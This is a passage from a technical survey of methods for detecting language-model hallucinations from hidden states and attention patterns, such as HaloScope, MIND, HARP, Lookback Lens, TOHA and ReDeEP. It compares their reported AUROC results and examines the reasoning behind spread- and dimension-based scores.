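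Du and colleagues report some evidence against this objection. They replaced their score in step 5 with other scores and trained the same classifier on the resulting labels. On TruthfulQA, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.660 with labels from semantic entropy, 0.691 with labels from CCS and 0.786 with HaloScope's labels. On TyDiQA-GP, the figures were 0.771, 0.828 and 0.940, in the same order. The leading directions must therefore contain information related to correctness, at least at the layers chosen using the validation answers.

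Du and colleagues also found the directions using TriviaQA and used them to score answers to TruthfulQA. The final AUROC was 0.763, close to the 0.786 obtained with TruthfulQA's own directions, which suggests that the directions don't represent only TriviaQA's topics. However, they still trained a new classifier on the TruthfulQA answers, so the test doesn't show that a finished detector works on new kinds of question. They acknowledge that the detector is less effective when the unlabelled data differ greatly from the test data.

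This evidence makes it unlikely that the directions encode only topic. They could still encode length or style, because a direction that separates long answers from short ones, or confident answers from hedged ones, could also work on both question sets. Differences in prompt format can't explain the main results, since all the questions in a set use the same template. A stronger test would hold topic and length constant and change only whether the answer is true, as Yeats and colleagues did for the log-determinant scores.

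### MIND: automatic labels from Wikipedia

MIND, the detector that Su and colleagues introduced, avoids relying on variance. It creates its own labelled examples from text that is already known to be mostly accurate:

1. Take a Wikipedia article and cut it off just before a randomly chosen entity, such as a person or place, somewhere after the first sentence.
2. Let the language model continue the text, and keep its output up to the end of the first sentence.
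3. If the continuation starts with the original entity, label it as correct. If the entity doesn't appear in it at all, label it as hallucinated.
4. Train a small neural network on the final layer's hidden state for the last token.

MIND's classifier learns from labels derived from Wikipedia, without anyone having to judge the answers. Its use of labels makes MIND closer to a supervised probe with noisy labels than to HaloScope. The labels concern facts rather than whatever varies most in the hidden states, and they also determine which direction indicates hallucination.

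The noise comes from assuming that only one continuation is right. If an article says "She was born in Warsaw" and the model writes "She was born in 1867", the rule counts the continuation as a hallucination even if the year is correct. Conversely, a continuation can start with the right entity and then say something false about it.

In a preliminary test with Llama-2-13B-chat, Su and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 examples and tested it on another 5,000. It predicted the automatic labels with 65% to 72% accuracy, depending on the layers and tokens it used. The last token of the final layer gave 71%.

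For the main evaluation, they used HELM, the human-labelled sentences mentioned above, and kept only the labels on which two annotators agreed. They report that MIND performed better than existing detectors. The human labels make this a more demanding test than the preliminary one. However, HELM's articles come from the same Wikipedia collection as MIND's training data. Even though the two sets don't overlap, the test provides little evidence of how well MIND works on other kinds of text.

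### HARP: directions from the model's own weights

A detector can also use directions that don't depend on any answers. *HARP* (Hu, Tu and colleagues, 2025) takes them from the unembedding matrix W, which turns the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token.

The singular value decomposition of W gives perpendicular directions vᵢ in the space of hidden states. Moving a hidden state by one unit along vᵢ changes the token scores by a vector whose length is the singular value σᵢ. If σᵢ is close to zero, the model can store information along that direction with almost no effect on the next word. HARP keeps only the directions with the smallest singular values, roughly the last 5%. In the main experiments, 256 directions worked best, which is about 6% of the 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

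Hu and colleagues call these directions the "reasoning subspace" and the rest the "semantic subspace". They show that removing the reasoning subspace barely changes which tokens rank highest. This confirms that it has little direct influence on the output, but not that it contains reasoning. A more cautious description is that it holds whatever the final layer represents but doesn't use to choose the next token. If this includes information about correctness, a detector could use information that perplexity misses.

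HARP decomposes W without labels or answers, but its final detector is supervised. It projects each token's hidden state onto the 256 directions, passes the result to a two-layer neural network, and takes the highest token score as the answer's score. Hu and colleagues train this network on ten sampled answers to each training question, labelling an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference is above 0.7 or its BLEURT score is above 0.5.

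HARP's AUROC ranged from 0.840 to 0.929 across four question sets and two models, well above all the methods in the comparison. None of those methods was a standard supervised probe, so most of the lead could come from HARP's use of labels. The paper's ablation is more informative because every version uses labels. On Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, the network reached 0.894 with the chosen directions, 0.595 with random directions from the same decomposition, and 0.704 with the same number of unprojected coordinates. The choice of directions matters when the network can use only 256 numbers, but the ablation doesn't test whether a network with access to the full hidden state could find the same information by itself.

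The test set is also unusual. Hu and colleagues call a question "known" if at least one of the model's sampled answers is correct. They trained only on known questions, then tested on the remaining known questions and all the unknown ones. Because none of the sampled answers to an unknown question is correct, a detector can score better by recognizing difficult questions instead of false answers.

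Hu and colleagues also ran HaloScope on these newer models. The table compares its AUROC with the original results.

| Model | Tested by | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Du and colleagues | 0.786 | 0.774 | 0.940 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Hu and colleagues | 0.630 | 0.853 | 0.690 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hu and colleagues | 0.706 | 0.762 | 0.533 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, HaloScope was no better than perplexity on any of these three sets. It was close to chance on TyDiQA-GP, where it had originally done best. Several things changed, including the models, the labelling rule and the mix of questions, so the table doesn't show the cause. Adding every unknown question raises the share of wrong answers in the test set. If HaloScope's unlabelled data came only from known questions, the test also involved the kind of shift that Du and colleagues warn about.

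*Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, a follow-up from the HaloScope group, suggests that the models themselves may be part of the explanation. Its two-dimensional plot of Llama-3.1-8B's final-layer states on TruthfulQA shows considerable overlap between correct and hallucinated answers. Such plots can hide differences that exist in the full space, and HaloScope worked best at middle layers, not the final one. The follow-up nevertheless supplements unlabelled data with a small set of labelled examples, which it uses to assign provisional labels to the unlabelled answers. It keeps only the labels it assigns with high confidence.

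## Can attention statistics show that an answer departs from its source text?

Many systems put text into the prompt for the model to work from, such as a news article to summarize. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search supplies passages relevant to the user's question. An answer can be unfaithful to this text without being false. If a document says that a bridge opened in 1932 but the correct year is 1923, the answer "1923" is unfaithful to the document even though it is true, and the faithful answer is false. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu et al., 2024) uses the term "contextual hallucination" for answers that depart from a correct source.

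Attention should be better evidence of whether an answer is faithful to its source than of whether it is true. Only attention moves information between tokens, so anything the answer takes from the document has to pass through it. A model that recalls a fact from its weights need not attend to the document at all, so low attention to the document is a plausible warning that the answer doesn't rely on it. Without a document there is no comparable sign, because true and false answers both come from the weights.

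### The lookback ratio

Chuang and colleagues compare a head's attention to the context with its attention to the text generated so far. At one step of generation, let C be the head's mean weight on the context tokens and G its mean weight on the answer's earlier tokens. Then:

Lookback ratio = C / (C + G)

For example, suppose a head puts weights of 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 on four context tokens, and 0.25 and 0.15 on two answer tokens. C is 0.15, G is 0.20, and the ratio is 0.43. The context receives 60% of the attention, but the ratio is below one half because C and G are averages per token.

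These averages make the ratio depend on a token's position in the answer. If the head still put 60% of its attention on the four context tokens after the answer had grown to 20 tokens, G would be 0.02 and the ratio would rise to 0.88. The first answer token has no earlier answer tokens to attend to, so *LEMON* (2026), a study of monitoring new models through their attention maps, sets G to zero there, which makes the ratio 1 for every head.

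### Lookback Lens: a classifier trained on the ratios

Lookback Lens averages each head's ratio over a span of the answer and gives the averages to a logistic regression. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the regression has 1,024 inputs, one per head. Chuang and colleagues trained the regression on the model's summaries of 1,000 news articles and its answers to 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, each with supporting documents in the prompt. GPT-4o labeled the hallucinated spans, and its labels matched human judgments 97% of the time in a check of 70 summaries.

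The table compares the AUROC of Lookback Lens with that of a classifier trained on the hidden states of layer 28. In the first pair of columns, the annotations also define where each span begins and ends. In the second pair, the detector scores windows of eight tokens, as it would have to in practice.

| Trained on → tested on | Marked spans, lookback | Marked spans, hidden states | Windows, lookback | Windows, hidden states |
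|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → questions | 0.912 | 0.914 | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Summaries → summaries | 0.888 | 0.833 | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Questions → summaries | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries → questions | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.660 | 0.588 |

Chuang and colleagues conclude that lookback ratios transfer to a new task better than hidden states do, and three of their four transfer comparisons support this. But when nobody has marked the spans in advance, Lookback Lens reaches an AUROC of only 0.66 on a new task. The hidden-state classifier did much better than Lookback Lens on windows from the task it was trained on, but lost nearly all of that ability on the other task.

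The classifier gave some heads positive weights and others negative weights. For heads with negative weights, more attention to the context was a sign of hallucination. An unweighted average of the ratios over all heads would therefore combine opposing signals. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the heads with negative weights keep the answer consistent with itself. Both groups helped detection. In the transfer from questions to summaries, a classifier using only the 100 heads with the most positive weights scored 0.754, while one using the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign scored 0.828.

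It is less clear how many heads a detector needs. The same transfer result fell to 0.712 with only ten heads. By contrast, *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* ranks the heads of Llama-3.1-70B individually and finds that a small subset carries most of the signal. The two results concern different models, and ranking heads individually doesn't measure what weak heads contribute together.

### TOHA: how far the answer lies from the prompt

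Without a classifier, someone still has to decide which heads to use. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, introduced TOHA, which averages a distance over a few heads. For each head, it works as follows:

1. Treat the tokens as points, and set the distance between two tokens to one minus the attention weight between them.
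2. Set the distances between prompt tokens to zero.
3. Find the shortest set of links that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. This is a minimum spanning forest.
4. Divide the total length of the links by the number of answer tokens.

Suppose the first answer token puts 0.6 of its attention on one prompt token, and the second puts 0.5 on the first answer token and less on everything else. The links have lengths 0.4 and 0.5, so the score is 0.45. If the first answer token instead puts only 0.2 on the prompt token and the rest on itself, the links have lengths 0.8 and 0.5. The score rises to 0.65, and TOHA is more likely to flag the answer.

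The name comes from topological data analysis, which tracks how points join into clusters as the permitted distance between neighbours grows. Bazarova and colleagues prove that their topological measure equals the length of the forest. When they skipped step 2 in their tests and kept the distances within the prompt, AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.39, and on one question set it dropped below 0.4 for both models.

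Bazarova and colleagues call TOHA training-free, but it uses a small set of answers labelled as hallucinated or grounded to select attention heads. It ranks the heads by how much their average scores differ between the two groups and keeps up to ten, using the same labelled answers to decide how many. About 50 labelled answers were enough for stable results.

The heads it selected were often among the model's 25 strongest copying heads. A copying head, or induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what followed it. Researchers can find these heads without hallucination labels, so Bazarova and colleagues also tested a version that averages the four strongest. The table gives AUROC on CoQA and on the MS MARCO questions in RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs in which annotators marked unsupported passages.

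| Method | Llama-2-7B, CoQA | Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | Mistral-7B, CoQA | Mistral-7B, MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOHA, heads chosen with labels | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| TOHA, four copying heads | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT, one sample | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
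| LLM-Check | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The label-free version clearly outperformed the other methods only on CoQA with Llama-2-7B. On MS MARCO it did slightly worse than maximum entropy, which needs no attention maps, and on CoQA with Mistral it did worse than both sampling methods, even though they used far fewer samples than usual. Labels added about 0.1 for Mistral and very little for Llama. However, another table in the paper swaps the two models' results with labels, so it is uncertain how much each model benefits.

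On newer models, the version with labels still worked well on reading comprehension, with an AUROC on SQuAD of 0.87 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.77 for Qwen2.5-7B. It did worse on the two sets of summaries, where its AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.69 across all five models.

HalluZig, another topological method, tracks attention graphs from layer to layer. According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), it feeds the resulting features to a supervised classifier, so, like Lookback Lens, it is not training-free.

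### Copying heads that have nothing to copy

A copying head that finds no match tends to put its attention on the first token of the prompt, which is often a marker with no content. Bazarova and colleagues saw this pattern more often in hallucinated answers. *INTRYGUE* (2026) uses it as a signal, measured by SinkRate, the largest amount of attention that any single token receives from the last tokens of the text, after normalization. The method averages SinkRate over the five heads with the highest induction scores, so selecting them requires no hallucination labels. In four settings with retrieved documents, hallucinated answers had higher SinkRates, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73.

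SinkRate and TOHA can give conflicting results for the same answer. If every answer token puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token, SinkRate is high, which indicates an error, but TOHA's distances are only 0.1, which indicates a faithful answer. Both scores can still work if copying produces sharper attention than a failed search does. Suppose each token of a grounded answer puts 0.8 of its attention on a different word of the document, and each token of a hallucinated answer puts 0.5 on the first token. TOHA's distance is then 0.2 for the grounded answer and 0.5 for the hallucinated one, and SinkRate is also higher for the hallucinated one. This agreement depends on how particular heads behave, which may differ in another model.

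### ReDeEP: context against stored knowledge

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ReDeEP* that using the document too little is only part of the problem, because the model may also add too much from memory. They measure the two separately.

The external context score measures how much the answer uses the document. For each answer token and attention head, it takes the 10% of context tokens that receive the most attention, averages their final-layer hidden states, and computes the cosine between this average and the answer token's final-layer state. The score therefore depends on both where the head attends and how closely the answer token's state resembles the states of those context tokens.

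The parametric knowledge score is meant to reflect the model's use of stored knowledge, which earlier research locates largely in the feedforward networks. ReDeEP uses the model's unembedding matrix to convert the hidden states before and after a layer's feedforward network into next-token probabilities, and measures how far the two distributions differ. It then adds up the knowledge scores of selected layers and subtracts a weighted sum of the context scores of selected heads.

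The rule for identifying copying heads uses only the model's weights, but Sun and colleagues used labelled validation data to choose the number of heads, the number of layers and the balance between the two scores. The chosen values ranged from 1 to 11 heads and from 1 to 30 layers. Thirty layers are nearly all of Llama-3-8B's 32, which fits poorly with their account that the later layers add too much stored knowledge.

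Their evidence on copying heads has three parts:

- In Llama-2-7B-chat, 1,006 of 1,024 heads had higher context scores for truthful answers. How strongly a head copies had a correlation of 0.41 with the size of this difference. The difference is therefore larger in copying heads but nearly universal.
- Sun and colleagues replaced the attention of 32 copying heads with random noise while the model processed truthful answers. This made the answers less probable than the same change to other heads in the same layers did. Copying heads thus help to produce truthful text, although the test doesn't establish that their failure caused the hallucinations.
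- For hallucinated passages, they found the span of the document that received the most attention and asked GPT-4o whether it contained the relevant information. It did in 77.5% of cases. Most of the time, the model attended to the right place and still wrote something unsupported.

On RAGTruth, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the model and version. Most of its predictive power came from the context score. For Llama-3-8B, the token-level version reached 0.734 with the context score alone, 0.610 with the knowledge score alone and 0.752 with both. The comparison with simpler methods is less certain. Perplexity and three other baselines have identical published results for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, which suggests a copying error.

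Bazarova and colleagues got much weaker results when they ran ReDeEP on two parts of RAGTruth, with an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.62 for the Llama-2 models. They tested questions and summaries separately, whereas Sun and colleagues pooled three tasks, so differences between tasks may explain some of the original performance.

Labels can also replace the rule for choosing heads. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) weights each head's context score by how well it separates labelled answers, and reports an AUC gain of 0.43 to 0.52 over the plain average. If those figures are on the usual 0-to-1 scale, the plain average had an AUC of at most 0.57, and probably below 0.5.

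### LLM-Check with reference text

The Attention Score from LLM-Check uses only each token's attention weight on itself, so it can't distinguish attention to a document from attention to the answer. Sriramanan and colleagues tested it with source text in the prompt. On RAGTruth summaries written by four other models and processed by Llama-2-7B, the overall AUROC was 0.583 for the Attention Score, 0.572 for the Hidden Score and 0.533 for perplexity. On Llama-2-7B's own summaries, all three AUROCs were about 0.54.

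The Attention and Hidden Scores did best on summaries by GPT-4, at 0.635 and 0.619. However, the detection rates for GPT-4 are all multiples of 1/27, so there were probably only 27 hallucinated summaries, and the standard error is about 0.08.

The second test used 500 examples from FAVA's training data, in which a language model had inserted errors into correct passages.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
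|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy ("logit entropy" in the paper) | 0.744 | 0.792 |
| Windowed entropy | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Perplexity | 0.742 | 0.735 |
| Attention Score | 0.696 | 0.719 |
| Hidden Score | 0.514 | not reported |

On this test, the output probabilities did better than the internal scores. Sriramanan and colleagues point out that inserting errors can disturb the probabilities of the whole passage. An edit that clashes with the surrounding text is easier to notice than an error the model made while writing fluently, so this test provides little evidence about natural hallucinations.

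### Does attention to a passage mean that the passage determined the answer?

How to interpret all these scores depends partly on an older dispute about whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often had no correlation with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and that very different attention patterns could give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that the alternative attention patterns performed poorly on a simple diagnostic test. Their experiments used recurrent networks, which are older than the models discussed here. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone should use attention to find out which inputs mattered when other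 methods exist for that purpose.

The structure of a transformer supports the objection. A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector computed from the token's hidden state, so a weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5. Later tokens can also get information from the document indirectly, by attending to an earlier answer token that has absorbed it. The 77.5% figure from ReDeEP is the most direct evidence that attention to the right passage isn't enough to make an answer faithful, although there is no comparable figure for faithful answers.

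Other experiments intervene on attention and find that this does affect the model's performance. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), preventing the answer options of multiple-choice questions from attending to the context lowered accuracy by 26.8% on average. In *INTRYGUE*, disabling the five strongest induction heads raised the model's loss and uncertainty more than disabling five random heads did. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) reports that, in a small Qwen model, removing the heads and feedforward layers its measure ranked highest did the most damage to identifying the source sentence.

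These interventions show that the model needs attention to use a document, but not that the amount of attention measures how much the document influenced a given answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) address that question more directly in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They describe plain averages over heads as unreliable, but when they learned a weight for each head from the effects of removing earlier tokens, attention identified influential tokens about as well as methods that need many removals. Attention can therefore indicate influence once the heads are calibrated. This calibration needs no hallucination labels, so a detector could in principle choose heads without them.

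A detector can also work without explaining the model's output well, as long as its score correlates with errors. The objection then becomes a concern about reliability, since a correlation found on one model or task may not hold on another. A source can also influence an answer without supporting it. For example, if a report gives sales of 5 million for 2019 and 7 million for 2020, a model that writes "5 million in 2020" has used a figure from the report but matched it to the wrong year.

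### Removing the document

A more direct way to test whether an answer relies on the document is to run the finished answer through a model twice, with and without the document. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) measures how much the average log-probability of a sentence's tokens falls when the document is absent. If it falls from −0.5 to −2.0, the sentence probably depends on the document. If it falls only from −1.1 to −1.2, the detector flags the sentence. A smaller drop always counts as weaker support, so the method needs no labels to set the score's direction. It also has no heads or layers to choose, and it needs labels only to set the decision threshold.

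On 600 RAGTruth responses containing 4,191 sentences, the method's AUC was 0.717 to 0.745 with six scoring models, none of which had written the answers. A classifier with additional features reached 0.773. Bouke found that a language-model judge and a fact-checking model with access to the whole document were both more accurate. However, with a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters, the method needed only about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation.

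*CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) applies the same comparison to internal representations instead of probabilities. It scores each token by how much the retrieved documents affect its representation, then smooths the scores because unsupported tokens tend to occur in runs.

A detector that removes the document may flag a faithful sentence if the scoring model learned the answer in training, because the sentence then stays probable without the source. For this reason, Bouke's method was weakest on short factual questions, which the scoring model could often answer without the document.

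## Why should spread or volume track a model's uncertainty?

Most of the hidden-state scores treat widely spread vectors as a sign of error. A sound mathematical argument supports this when the vectors come from several sampled answers. When they come from the tokens of a single answer, researchers have proposed several explanations, some of which lead to opposite predictions.

### The entropy argument for sampled answers

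Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome of a random draw is. For a continuous quantity with probability density f, the corresponding measure is differential entropy, h = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx. A Gaussian (normal) distribution with variance σ² has differential entropy ½ log(2πeσ²), which depends only on the variance.

Chen and colleagues justify EigenScore with the version of this formula for vectors. Suppose the embeddings of a model's possible answers to a question follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, with covariance matrix C. The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary independently, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its direction. The entropies of independent quantities add up, so:

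h = ½ log(2πeλ₁) + … + ½ log(2πeλ_d) = ½ log det C + (d/2)(log 2π + 1)

The last term is the same for every question, so ranking questions by log-determinant gives the same order as ranking them by entropy. Doubling the standard deviation along one direction multiplies its eigenvalue by four and adds ½ log 4 = 0.69 to the entropy. Replacing one certain answer with two equally likely ones adds the same amount to the entropy of a discrete distribution.

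EigenScore uses a K-by-K matrix for K answers instead of a d-by-d matrix, but this makes little difference because, once the software adds the constant α to the diagonal, the two log-determinants differ by (d − K) log α, which is the same for every question. With ten answers and 4,096 coordinates, this amounts to assigning a variance of α to the 4,086 directions outside the span of the answers.

The argument rests on four assumptions:

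- The samples come from the model's own distribution over answers. Chen and colleagues use a low temperature and allow only the five most probable tokens at each step. These settings make unlikely answers rarer, so the samples tend to understate the model's uncertainty.
- Distances between embeddings reflect differences in meaning.
- The embeddings form a roughly Gaussian cloud.
- There are enough samples for the number of dimensions. Ten answers can vary around their mean in at most nine directions, so they reveal very little about a covariance matrix with 4,096 rows.

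The assumption about meaning is doubtful for short factual answers. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that sentence encoders place texts close together when they share vocabulary and sentence structure, whether or not the texts are true. In his example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both plausible answers to a question about Australia's capital, so their embeddings should be close. If a model alternates between them, the measured spread may be small even though the answers contradict each other. Marín presents this as a working hypothesis. It applies most directly to methods that use an external encoder, such as Semantic Volume, because a language model's own hidden states come from a different kind of training.

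The Gaussian assumption fails when a model's outputs are split between two distinct answers. Suppose the embeddings form two equally large clusters at −1 and +1 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The Gaussian formula gives an entropy of 1.42, while the true value is about −0.19 (differential entropy can be negative). Moving the clusters to −2 and +2 raises the formula's result to 2.11, but the true entropy stays the same because there are still two equally likely answers. The log-determinant rises here because the answers are farther apart, not because entropy is higher, though this sensitivity to distance may still be useful for detecting errors.

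### Why the argument doesn't cover the tokens of one answer

This justification doesn't apply to the Hidden Score, although its formula is nearly the same as EigenScore's. A covariance matrix estimates uncertainty when its vectors are repeated draws from one distribution, but each token of an answer is drawn from a different distribution because it depends on the tokens before it.

The uncertainty of a whole answer is the sum of the average uncertainties at each position. Measuring the uncertainty at the fifth token through spread would require several alternative fifth tokens after the same first four, but a single answer contains only one. The distance between its fifth and sixth hidden states mainly reflects differences between the two words and their roles in the sentence.

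The spread of a response's hidden states can be a poor guide to the model's uncertainty. A model reciting a memorized poem is almost certain of every word, but its hidden states span a large volume because the words vary. If a model instead chooses at random between "yes, yes, yes" and "no, no, no", it is uncertain, but the hidden states of either answer span a small volume because the words repeat.

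There is still some empirical link between the geometry of hidden states and uncertainty. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates how many dimensions a prompt's token states occupy at each layer. Across several models and estimation methods, this number correlated strongly with the prompt's average surprisal, which is the mean negative log-probability the model assigns to its tokens. It also rose when the researchers shuffled the tokens, which destroys grammar and meaning.

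This is the best evidence that the spread of one text's tokens tracks a form of uncertainty. However, average surprisal is the logarithm of perplexity, which a detector can compute directly from the output probabilities. Surprisal also differs from falsehood, since a correct but unusual name has high surprisal and a popular misconception has low surprisal.

### Conflict inside the model, or drift towards noise

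Sriramanan and colleagues give a reason why hidden states would change when a text is false, but not why they would spread out. Yeats and colleagues describe the larger volume as a sign of a "more diffuse representation", which restates the observation without explaining it.

Raimondi and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism for the D-Score, in which "conflict directions" hold the model's evidence against a false claim. They limit this explanation to false claims that an ideal probe, with access to everything inside the model, would rate as unlikely to be true, and they acknowledge that nobody can build such a probe. This makes the explanation hard to refute, because any error the D-Score misses might be one that even the ideal probe would miss, or one that changed only the length of the hidden states.

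Experiments by Raimondi and colleagues partly test this explanation. If internal conflict raises the score, correct passages that the model represents as false should also score high and cause false alarms. When they removed the correct passages that each model had labeled hallucinated when asked directly, the D-Score's AUROC hardly changed. It went from 0.629 to 0.619 on Llama-2-7B, from 0.670 to 0.671 on Llama-3-8B, and from 0.639 to 0.632 on Vicuna-7B. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a model's direct verdict may not match what it represents. When Sriramanan and colleagues asked Llama-2-7B to judge FAVA passages, its verdicts had an AUROC of 0.503, close to chance.

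In his thesis on EigenTrack, Ettori proposes a drift towards noise, which would make the spectrum more even. If the total variance stays fixed, a more even spectrum has a higher log-determinant. For example, eigenvalues of 1.9 and 0.1 give a log-determinant of −1.66, while eigenvalues of 1 and 1, which have the same sum, give 0.

### Local intrinsic dimension

*Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yin, Srinivasa and Chang, 2024) measures spread around one answer in a collection of answers. It takes the last token's hidden state from each answer and finds the states nearest to the one being tested. Doubling the distance searched around that state doubles the number of neighbours if the states lie along a line, and quadruples it if they lie on a flat surface. The local intrinsic dimension is the exponent of this growth, which is 1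 for a line and 2 for a surface.

If Q₁ to Q_T are the distances to the T nearest neighbours, the basic estimate is:

m = 1 / average of log(Q_T / Qⱼ), for j = 1 to T − 1

When the neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, a pattern consistent with a line, the estimated dimension is 1.27. When they are at distances 1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, a pattern consistent with a surface, it is 2.53. Both estimates are too high because they use only four neighbours. Yin and colleagues use 500 neighbours from 2,000 answers, and a second version of the method corrects for uneven density.

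One argument for flagging answers with a high dimension is that a true answer resembles natural human text, which is highly structured, while a false one mixes the human distribution of the prompt with the more complex distribution of the model. But the model also wrote the true answers, so they mix the same two distributions.

Averaged over four question sets with no examples in the prompt, the corrected version had an AUROC of 0.746 on Llama-2-7B and 0.764 on Llama-2-13B, compared with 0.694 and 0.736 for semantic entropy with ten samples. The labels came from a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5. Adding five examples to the prompt removed most of the advantage. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the two methods then scored 0.729 and 0.728 on the 7B model, and semantic entropy was ahead by 0.012 on the 13B model.

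The method needs only one pass for each new answer and no correctness labels for the estimate, but it needs a reference collection. About 200 neighbours were enough to match the best entropy-based method. Yin and colleagues also propose a way to choose the layer without labels, which is to use the one right after the layer with the highest total dimension. They derived this rule by comparing dimension with detection performance, so it still needs testing on other models.

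In a test of the mixing hypothesis, the model was given the first half of a correct answer and wrote the rest. Asked who starred in the Flint films, it completed "James" with "Garner" instead of "Coburn". At the last token, this mixed answer had the highest dimension, 6.98, compared with 5.05 for the model's own wrong answer, "John Cusack", and 4.79 for the correct one. Averaged over all tokens, the mixed answer had the lowest dimension, 7.04, compared with 8.64 for "John Cusack" and 7.54 for the correct answer. The example therefore supports the hypothesis only at the last token, which is the position the detector uses.

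### Does the signal come from spread or from location?

The dimension estimate can also rise because a point is far from its neighbours. The neighbours are then all about equally distant, which raises the estimate. For example, neighbours at distances 10, 11, 12 and 13 give an estimate of 5.89, even though all the points could lie on one line. An answer outside the main group can therefore receive a high score because of its position alone.

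One of Yin and colleagues' results fits this interpretation. Detection improved as they compared each answer with more neighbours, and was best when the neighbours included nearly the whole collection. A comparison that broad is no longer local and depends heavily on how far the answer lies from the rest. HaloScope similarly labels answers far from the mean as hallucinated.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) provides further evidence that location matters. In eleven models from five families, information about correctness occupied a subspace of only two to eight dimensions, within hidden states of at least 768. In this subspace, detection reduced to comparing an answer with the average for correct answers and the average for incorrect ones. The paper leaves open why the results differ for free-form answers.

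A log-determinant can't use this kind of information directly. Rotating all of a text's hidden states together leaves their lengths and the angles between them unchanged, so the Gram matrix and the Hidden Score stay the same. The score therefore can't distinguish a direction that represents truth from any other direction. It can detect an error only if the error also changes those lengths or angles.

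### Where the predictions conflict

The explanations concern different sets of vectors, so some of them only seem to conflict. For example, sampled answers could spread out while the tokens within each answer become more alike. Other conflicts are harder to resolve.

| Explanation | What it compares | Expected sign of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers | Embeddings of several answers | Greater spread |
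| Conflict directions | Tokens of one text | A few additional strong directions |
| Drift towards noise | Recent tokens of one text | A more even spectrum, closer to that of a random matrix |
| Local intrinsic dimension | Last tokens of many answers | Higher dimension |
| Imitation of format | One model's processing of a text | Lower dimension |

The last row comes from *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025). Correlation dimension measures how quickly the number of pairs of points within a given distance grows as that distance increases. On a text about process theism, a philosophical view of God, models that recalled the correct names had a higher dimension than models that made names up. Falcon3-10B had a dimension of 8.49 and Falcon3-7B 6.68, while the much larger Qwen2.5-32B had 4.42. Every model below 5.0 hallucinated. The paper suggests that recalling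 a name draws on distant parts of the text, while a hallucinating model mostly imitates the format.

This is the opposite of what Yin and colleagues expect, but they compare answers from one model, while the correlation-dimension result compares several models on a single text. They found a similar reversal when they compared versions of one model. As they trained Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, its average dimension and accuracy tended to rise together, and the dimension dipped when accuracy did. A high dimension can therefore indicate a better model, even though it can also indicate a worse answer among those from a single model.

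Conflict and noise would also affect the spectrum differently. A few strong directions that represent counter-evidence would stand out from a random background and move the spectrum further from the random-matrix law, while drift towards noise would move it closer. Both could raise the Hidden Score, so a good result for that score can't show which explanation is right.

Dimension also changes for reasons unrelated to whether an answer is true. *Less is More* (2025) reports that fine-tuning alters the local dimension of token states in ways specific to the training data. The same measure can show when training has converged or a model has started to overfit.

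### A controlled test with known errors

The workshop study by Yeats and colleagues is the most direct test of what affects single-answer scores. In it, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes correct and altered answers in a fixed sentence. The study uses 550 correct question-answer pairs: 400 multiplications of numbers from 40 to 59, 70 dates of historical events, and 80 counts of a repeated word.

The researchers introduced five kinds of fault, each at three levels of severity. The table gives the AUROC for wrong numbers at the mildest and most severe levels.

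| Questions | Mildest error | Hidden Score | Attention Score | Largest error | Hidden Score | Attention Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1–9 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 100–999 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Historical dates | 1–5 years | 0.66 | 0.61 | 21–50 years | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Word counts | 1 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| All three pooled | As above | 0.56 | 0.55 | As above | 0.57 | 0.60 |

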